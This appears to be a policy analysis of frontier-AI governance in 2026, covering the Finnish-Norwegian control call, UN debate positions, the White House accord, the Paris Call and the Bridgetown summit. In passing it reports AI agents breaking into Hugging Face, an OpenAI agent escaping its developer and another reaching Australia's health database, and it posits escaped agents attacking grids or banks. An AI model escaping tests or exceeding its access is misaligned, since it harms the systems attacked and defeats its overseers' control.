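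The text does not ask for a slowdown. Støre went further in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), saying that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them.

Twenty-two leaders supported the call at launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and one signatory was the president of the European Commission, so they represented 20 countries:

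- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Elsewhere:** Australia and Canada

Half of these countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration. South Africa had not, and its signature this time suggests that frontier safety appeals to some governments that Britain did not originally invite. No Latin American or Caribbean leader signed at launch.

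The call remained open to other leaders. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission as signatories in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Another country may have joined, or the count may include Finland twice. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, so the governments with the most power over frontier developers were missing. The main exception was the European Commission, which has power over developers because of the EU's large market and its AI Act.

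Some of the absent governments wanted to lead their own efforts. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global principles and standards. The G20 is wider than the G7 and includes India, Brazil and South Africa, but most UN members do not belong to it.

On 9 November governments, researchers and leading AI companies agreed to another statement, the Paris call for AI safety and security. They pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026). Stubb joined the meeting by video. The statement also borrows from the access agenda, as its signatories want advanced AI that is safe, secure, useful and "widely available to all" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and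 security*, 2026). The pledges on testing and warnings, this time made by companies too, are close to the first two Finnish and Norwegian demands.

### What other states wanted

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five statements four years earlier. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from governments outside the Western AI powers and China. Six of these statements fall into four groups by what the speakers asked for.

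| Main request | Country | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A part in writing the rules | Barbados | Rules should be ones "that every State has had the opportunity to shape" |
| | South Africa | Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules" |
| Money and infrastructure | DR Congo | Supports the UN's proposed fund and the Global Dialogue |
| Freedom to develop AI | India | Each nation has a right to its own models and deployment strategies |
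| | Nigeria | Fear should not decide the country's technological future |
| Pacing without exclusion | Pakistan | Slowing down must not let a few countries or companies control access |

Türkiye wanted a UN convention on AI, which every member could help negotiate. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed regulating in advance and offered limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents. He made the offer two months after agents had broken into Hugging Face.

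Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, gave the most direct answer to the developers, telling the Security Council that his country took calls for pacing seriously but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Whether pacing would become gatekeeping depends on its terms. If governments agreed that no company could train a model more capable than today's best until outside testers had approved its safeguards, a university in Lahore could keep adapting an open-weight model because its work would be well below the limit. Its gap with the leading developers might even narrow while they waited for approval.

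The same rule could also do what Dar feared. If it restricted only the release of new models, developers could keep using their strongest systems privately while everyone else had only older ones. If the limit never changed, a Pakistani company might need a licence in 2035 to build what an American company had built without one in 2026. A pacing agreement could avoid both problems by covering developers' internal use and requiring regular reviews of the limit. States like Pakistan would need to take part in the negotiations to get such terms.

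Nigeria was the most sceptical of the six. Vice President Kashim Shettima, speaking for President Bola Tinubu, told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that people could use AI to wage war but stressed what it could do for health, education and farming. Nigeria had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Iluobe and Selvan rated its national strategy's emphasis on safety as high. The speech therefore reads more as a refusal to put risk first than as a rejection of safety rules. It also shows how alarm over frontier models can put off a government that might otherwise support some controls.

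India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem". A government could invoke that right to protect its efforts to build models in its own languages, but also to refuse foreign inspection of a dangerous model. The second use could matter to India, which has companies that train large models. Jaishankar also promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the Global South, which fits India's ambition to lead those countries and speak for them.

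DR Congo and South Africa linked AI to their minerals. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the Congolese prime minister, said the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide" and mentioned cobalt. Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, wanted more mineral processing and technological development in Africa. Minerals give these countries something to bargain with, which many poorer states lack. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries, so withholding it would hurt carmakers more than AI developers.

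Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made a procedural claim that any small state could support, and two months later her country co-hosted a summit with the UN in Bridgetown. A government that cannot afford to send anyone gains little from an opportunity to shape the rules. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay proposed a trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel, to help poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups pay to take part. The trust fund would cost far less than the $3 billion fund for AI capacity, and it might do more to increase a state's influence over frontier rules.

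Few of these positions conflict with controls on frontier models. South Africa's president, for example, signed the Finnish and Norwegian call three days before Lamola asked for an African role in making the rules. Schattschneider expected intense conflicts to push milder ones off the agenda, and at the Security Council the risk of losing control did crowd out capacity-building. It did not in the General Assembly, where every state gets a turn to speak and chooses its own subject. France had chosen both the subject and the briefers for the Council.

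### Agreements among a few parties

While most governments were making speeches, the United States and China reached an arrangement on AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation calls it a narrow deal and contrasts it with the coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's universal processes. In July, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a comment from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), had already described the major powers as beginning to agree about catastrophic risks. It observed that India and many countries in the Global South were more concerned with who has access to frontier models and on what conditions.

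A two-party deal on incidents makes sense because companies in these two countries build most frontier models. It could also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agent escaped a test and attacked a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate unless Washington could explain quickly and be believed. Other countries would also benefit if the deal averted a crisis. But it would not by itself entitle them to a warning, which they might want if an agent reached their own systems, as one reached Australia's health database.

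AI companies signed the other agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September, six days after Kratsios spoke at the Security Council. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the commitments are voluntary and that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so the title does not limit the accord to systems more capable than people.

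The accord soon led to deadlines. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

| | Finnish and Norwegian call | White House accord |
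|---|---|---|
| Parties | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | The US government and AI companies |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent evaluators with enough access to models | Auditors hired by the companies |
| Deadline | None | 31 December 2026 for auditors |
| Help for other countries | Access to expertise and trusted evaluation | None announced |
| Legal force | None | None |

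Within ten weeks the accord had dates and named companies, which the broader appeals lacked. It also brought in Meta, whose chief executive had avoided endorsing pacing. In 2025 researchers had recommended outside reviews of the companies' safety frameworks, and the auditors could provide something similar. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can pick a lenient one. The auditors are also due to be in place a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. An audit of internal controls can establish whether a company follows its procedures, but it may not reveal what the company's models can do.

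Other governments did not help choose these standards, although their hospitals, banks and ministries use the companies' models. These governments will probably depend on the companies or the White House for information about the results. But they have some power as customers. Kenya's health ministry, for example, could ask to see a developer's audit before signing a contract, and a joint request from several ministries would be harder to refuse.

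## Bridgetown, November 2026: one summit for both agendas

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Bridgetown, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, asked for any government that buys an AI model to have the right to cut it off, a stronger right than seeing the developer's audit. The co-hosts, Barbados and the UN, called the meeting the Special Summit on AI Safety, bringing back the word "safety", which was missing from the titles of the Paris and New Delhi summits. They also held one roundtable on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

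### Why Barbados hosted

In September, António Guterres said there was no time to prepare a summit on runaway AI for the General Assembly's high-level week. By 31 October, *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (Nationnews, 2026) was reporting that such a summit was just over three weeks away. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said it would build on the autumn's momentum (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). By then, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call.

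Mottley said that small states often have no chance to comment on rules that affect them. Guterres agreed that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, as EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. Other Caribbean governments had made similar requests. The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reported that Bahamian minister Sebastian Bastian asked for small islands to be included in AI projects from the outset and warned that access would mean little without the capacity to use and sustain the technology.

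Guterres also told the summit that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI, allAfrica reports. This cannot be literally true, since the whole General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The number is probably another version of the 118 figure.

Barbados has no frontier developer to protect, which made it a more neutral host than Britain or India. But it is not typical of the countries that most need help. The World Bank classes it as a high-income economy, and its main handicap is a population of under 300,000, too small to staff many specialised offices. Sharing such offices with its neighbours could solve much of that problem, whereas DR Congo would also need far more money.

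### Who took part

The UN expected about 150 participants at the hybrid meeting, including Finnish and Norwegian ministers, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the Scientific Panel. In a Chinese-language report, Xinhua counted more than 250 participants from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society.

The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the UN expected Chinese experts to attend. If those were the delegates, neither country sent a minister who could make commitments on the spot. There seems to be no public list of delegations, so it is hard to tell which governments stayed away. French President Emmanuel Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke by video.

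The organisers excluded military AI from the discussions. Guterres raised it anyway, repeating his support for a ban on autonomous weapons.

### What the Call to Action asks for

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. The UN had not planned a negotiated outcome, so the Call is not binding. It also seems to have no signatories, which makes it weaker than the New Delhi declaration, whose endorsers can at least be reminded of what they accepted.

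According to Xinhua, the Call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants and the two hosts made other demands alongside the Call.

| Who would have to act | Demand | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Meet basic transparency requirements and accept independent evaluation | Guterres |
| | Pay for damage by their agents and let buyers cut off a model | Mottley |
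| Rich states and other funders | Invest more in AI capacity in the Global South | The Call |
| | Help to provide shared regional pools of GPUs | Participants |
| | Help every country put safety measures into practice | Guterres |
| All governments | Agree a risk management framework | Guterres |
| | Build stronger institutions to manage and respond to AI risks | Participants |
| | Support an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control | Participants, according to Mottley |

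The grouping is approximate. For example, the appeal for investment is addressed to governments in general, so a wealthy state could conclude that someone else should pay.

Guterres gave two versions of the main demand on the same day. Speaking for himself, he asked states to develop a framework "within the next year", according to an Al Jazeera report republished by Grenada Chronicle as *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). But when he announced the summit's call, he asked them only to "begin discussions" on one, which they could do with a single meeting.

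### A framework without a treaty

Gill said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use it to build up their own arrangements for AI safety. Guterres listed six elements:

- safety measures that all countries have in common
- similar methods of testing
- clear standards and protections
- a minimum level of openness
- outside evaluators and overseers for the most advanced models
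- help for every country to apply the rest

He thought states could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

Suppose Ghana tests a banking chatbot and finds that it reveals customers' account details. If the two countries used shared terms and comparable tests, a regulator in Bridgetown could understand the result, repeat only the parts that depend on local conditions, and question the supplier, rather than start again. Guterres said no single model suits every country, so each country would decide which safeguards to make compulsory.

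Independent evaluation of frontier models is much harder to arrange this way. States can agree on what makes a good test, but evaluators also need access to the model, and before release only the developer or a government with power over the developer can grant it. A voluntary framework would therefore help most with systems already on sale and with open-weight models. Guterres wanted "independent and credible oversight", but he does not seem to have said who would provide it.

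The timetable is tight. After the Global Digital Compact, UN members took 11 months to pass a resolution setting up the Panel and the Dialogue, and that resolution contained no safety standards. States could use the Dialogue's session in May 2027 to negotiate a framework, if a government offers to write the first draft. Guterres will have left office by then. He said he would advise his successor on the need to control AI, but the UN had not chosen one at the time of the summit.

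### Local tests and emergency teams

Guterres wanted every country to be able to check whether AI systems work safely in local conditions. The Scientific Panel's brief, published the day before the summit, named Caribbean creoles among the languages in which models perform worse and can be less safe.

Barbados could test this with fairly little work. Many Barbadians speak Bajan, an English-based creole, as well as standard English. The safety institutes' multilingual exercise used up to 699 questions per language. If a Bajan speaker needed five minutes to mark each answer, marking one model's answers would take about 58 hours. Translation and checking would add to this, and Barbados would also want its own questions, perhaps about hurricane warnings. The results would help the government choose a supplier and could also expose safeguards that people can bypass in Bajan.

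The shortage of emergency staff is more serious. Citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, Gill said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, which handle events such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most have no team.

Guterres also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, such as an agent that escapes a test but does no damage. All four briefers at the Security Council had made a similar request. But a warning about a runaway agent does little to help a hospital if nobody there or in the government knows how to act on it. A response team would make the warning useful and could handle ordinary ransomware attacks the rest of the time.

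### Regional pools of GPUs

Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies together give countries a basic level of computing power through regional pools of GPUs. A pool can be much smaller than the separate facilities it replaces, because few countries need their chips all the time.

If ten countries each needed 16 GPUs for three months a year to adapt an open-weight model, buying them separately would take 160 GPUs, which would sit idle for the other nine months. A shared pool of 48 could serve three countries at a time and all ten within the year. Running 48 GPUs all year would cost about $470,000 at India's subsidised price, or $47,000 per country. It would cost at least twice as much at ordinary commercial rates.

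The countries would still have to agree on where to put the machines, whose chips to buy and who gets to use them first. A start-up and a regulator might want to use the machines in the same week, and the start-up is more likely to have a minister's support. Reserving some hours for regulators and auditors would help protect public testing.

A pool of computing power would add less to frontier safety than its cost suggests. Closed models run on their developers' computers, so a tester needs an account and permission more than GPUs. The pool would help testers examine open-weight models, but the region would still lack skilled testers and local data. The Panel considers data the most neglected investment. A donor who paid only for chips could leave a region with more computing power than it can use.

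### Developer liability and the buyer's cut-off

When asked during a public conversation with Guterres, Mottley said that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

Collecting the money would be difficult. The bank would have to prove which agent broke in, probably using records that the developer holds. It would then need a court willing to hear the case and a way to collect from a company whose assets are abroad. Barbados could make it easier to identify the agent by requiring developers to keep and hand over agents' records. It could also make developers liable without proof of carelessness, so the bank wouldn't have to show what a company in California should have done differently. Collecting from the company would probably require help from American courts.

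Responsibility is clearest when an agent escapes from its developer, as OpenAI's did in July. If a criminal tells a commercial agent to rob the bank, the developer will blame the criminal. If the criminal uses an altered open-weight model, the developer may not know about the attack.

Mottley also said yes when asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" for an emergency. She wanted the power to end access to be "a condition of the sale". For systems that ministries buy, a contract could provide most of this power by letting the government close its accounts at once, recover its data and stop paying. Barbados is a tiny customer, so a large developer might give up the sale rather than accept these terms, but a standard contract for the whole Caribbean would be harder to refuse.

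The cut-off would not protect the bank in the first example, because an agent attacking from abroad does not need the Barbadian government's account. Residents could also get around a national block. If a hospital depended on the model, the government would need a replacement before cutting off access. After Washington's hold on Anthropic's Fable 5, buyers might also want a guarantee that a service will continue when a foreign government wants to stop it, which Mottley's clause would not provide.

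### The Paris Call

On 9 November, two weeks before the Bridgetown summit, Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The resulting statement, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), concentrates on frontier models and contains three main commitments. Its full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

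The signatories first promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

The second commitment is about responsibility. Developers promise to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and build in ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Policymakers recognise the need for legal frameworks that clarify who is accountable for "large-scale damages", including across borders. This comes close to Mottley's demand about the bank, but a loss that would be a crisis in Barbados might not count as large-scale elsewhere.

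Under the third, governments, researchers and developers will share information about serious incidents and early warning signs. Policymakers also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The shutdown promise is useful because a developer that cannot stop its own model has few options in an emergency. However, the signatories did not agree on what should trigger a shutdown, and only the developer would be able to carry one out. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that there are no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Call is too weak. Each company can therefore still decide how much danger is acceptable, as it could under the commitments made at Seoul.

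The Paris Call contains little on capacity-building. The signatories recognise that existing networks can make evaluation methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions, but they promise no money or training.

Published counts of the signatories vary, partly because more joined later.

| Date of the count | Source | Governments | Companies or company leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
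| 10 November | Stanciuc | 6 | 10 |
| 10 November | Government.nl | 9 | 9 |
| 20 November | Gill, in Global Issues | 17 | 10 |
| 23 November | Macron, in allAfrica | 18 | 11 |

Stanciuc's list leaves out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, which are on the Dutch government's list, but includes the company Sakana AI. Sierra Leone is the only African country on either list, and neither includes a country from Latin America or the Caribbean. The company signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Paris Call cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork, although Mistral had still not published its promised framework by June.

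The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the talks, but the United States did not sign the Call. China did not sign either, so the Call had no support from the two governments with the most power over frontier developers. Google and Meta also did not sign.

### Access to markets

In his message to Bridgetown, Macron argued that agreeing to the Call's principles should be a condition of access to markets. This is Mottley's condition of sale on a larger scale. Barbados can refuse to buy a model for its own ministries, while the EU could shut a developer out of a market of hundreds of millions of customers. The prospect of losing them might persuade Google or Meta to sign.

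France could not close the EU's single market by itself, so Macron would need the agreement of other member states. They would also have to turn the principles into duties a regulator can check, because otherwise a company could sign and enter the market without changing anything. The EU already has binding rules in its AI Act, so Macron's idea would add most in countries without such a law.

A company might make a safer version of its model only for Europe. Testers in Barbados would benefit if the developer applied the safeguards everywhere, but not if it switched them on only in Europe. The American government would probably treat the condition as a trade barrier, and poorer countries that adopted it might wait longer for new products.

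Smith wanted faster adoption, especially in the Global South, but acknowledged that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety". Microsoft had signed the Paris Call's safety promises, but it also sells AI services, so it would gain from faster adoption.

### Are safety and inclusion inseparable?

Mottley told the summit that a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. Her argument is strong for deployment risk. If a ministry buys a medical chatbot and nobody can test it in the patients' language, that lack of capacity puts patients in danger.

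It is weaker for frontier risk. A well-staffed regulator in Bridgetown could limit the damage from an escaped agent but could not stop a company in California from training it. Some safety measures also work without including other countries. The narrow deal between the United States and China on incidents could prevent a crisis that would hurt Barbados, although Barbados had no part in the deal. And some forms of inclusion have little to do with safety, such as free computing time for a start-up that makes advertisements.

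| Proposal | Use for frontier safety | Use for capacity-building | Main competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management framework | Common tests and incident terms | A starting point for countries with no rules | Diplomats' time |
| Independent evaluation before release | High, if evaluators get access | Low, unless poorer countries take part | Expert staff |
| Testing in local languages | Finds safeguards that fail outside English | Trains testers and produces reusable data | Testers' time |
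| Incident response teams | Limit the damage from attacks and escaped agents | Protect public services every day | Salaries |
| Regional GPU pools | Limited to open-weight models | High, with skilled staff and data | Money for data and training |
| Developer liability | Gives developers a reason to take care | Helps only countries that can bring a case | Legal staff |
| Buyer's cut-off | Low | Makes governments less dependent on a supplier | Money for a replacement |

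Local testing and incident response most plausibly serve both agendas. But a $10 million fund could pay for either several teams of testers or a pool of chips, and calling both "safety" would not settle which should come first. The label might even obscure the choice, because a donor could pay for GPUs and report the money as AI safety spending.

### Reactions and doubts about enforcement

Finland's transport and communications ministry said the summit's main message was that AI should be human-centred and well governed, with its benefits shared more evenly. Its minister, Lulu Ranne, said the meeting had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Guterres had gone further than that call, saying the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". His statement amounts to support for pacing AI development,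 but none of the framework's six elements would slow a developer down.

Some of the reaction in Barbados was about concerns other than frontier risk. Robert Chase wrote in *Do they really think Skynet is coming?* (Barbados Today, 2026) that he pays attention when developers say their systems need safeguards, but that his own thoughts were "closer to home".

Al Jazeera judged that international regulation was still distant because the United States and China were competing for the lead, and that American regulators were unlikely to step in soon. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) noted that the industry was still divided over a slowdown, and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the head of Nvidia wanted to press ahead. Ten days after the summit, the White House announced deadlines for American companies' auditors under its own accord, without waiting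 for a UN framework.

Mottley thought voluntary promises would not be enough. She warned that "the horse has already bolted" and said only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power. Governments can do some of that work without waiting for the UN. Barbados could put a cut-off clause in its next contract and give its banks a right to sue, and its neighbours could copy both.
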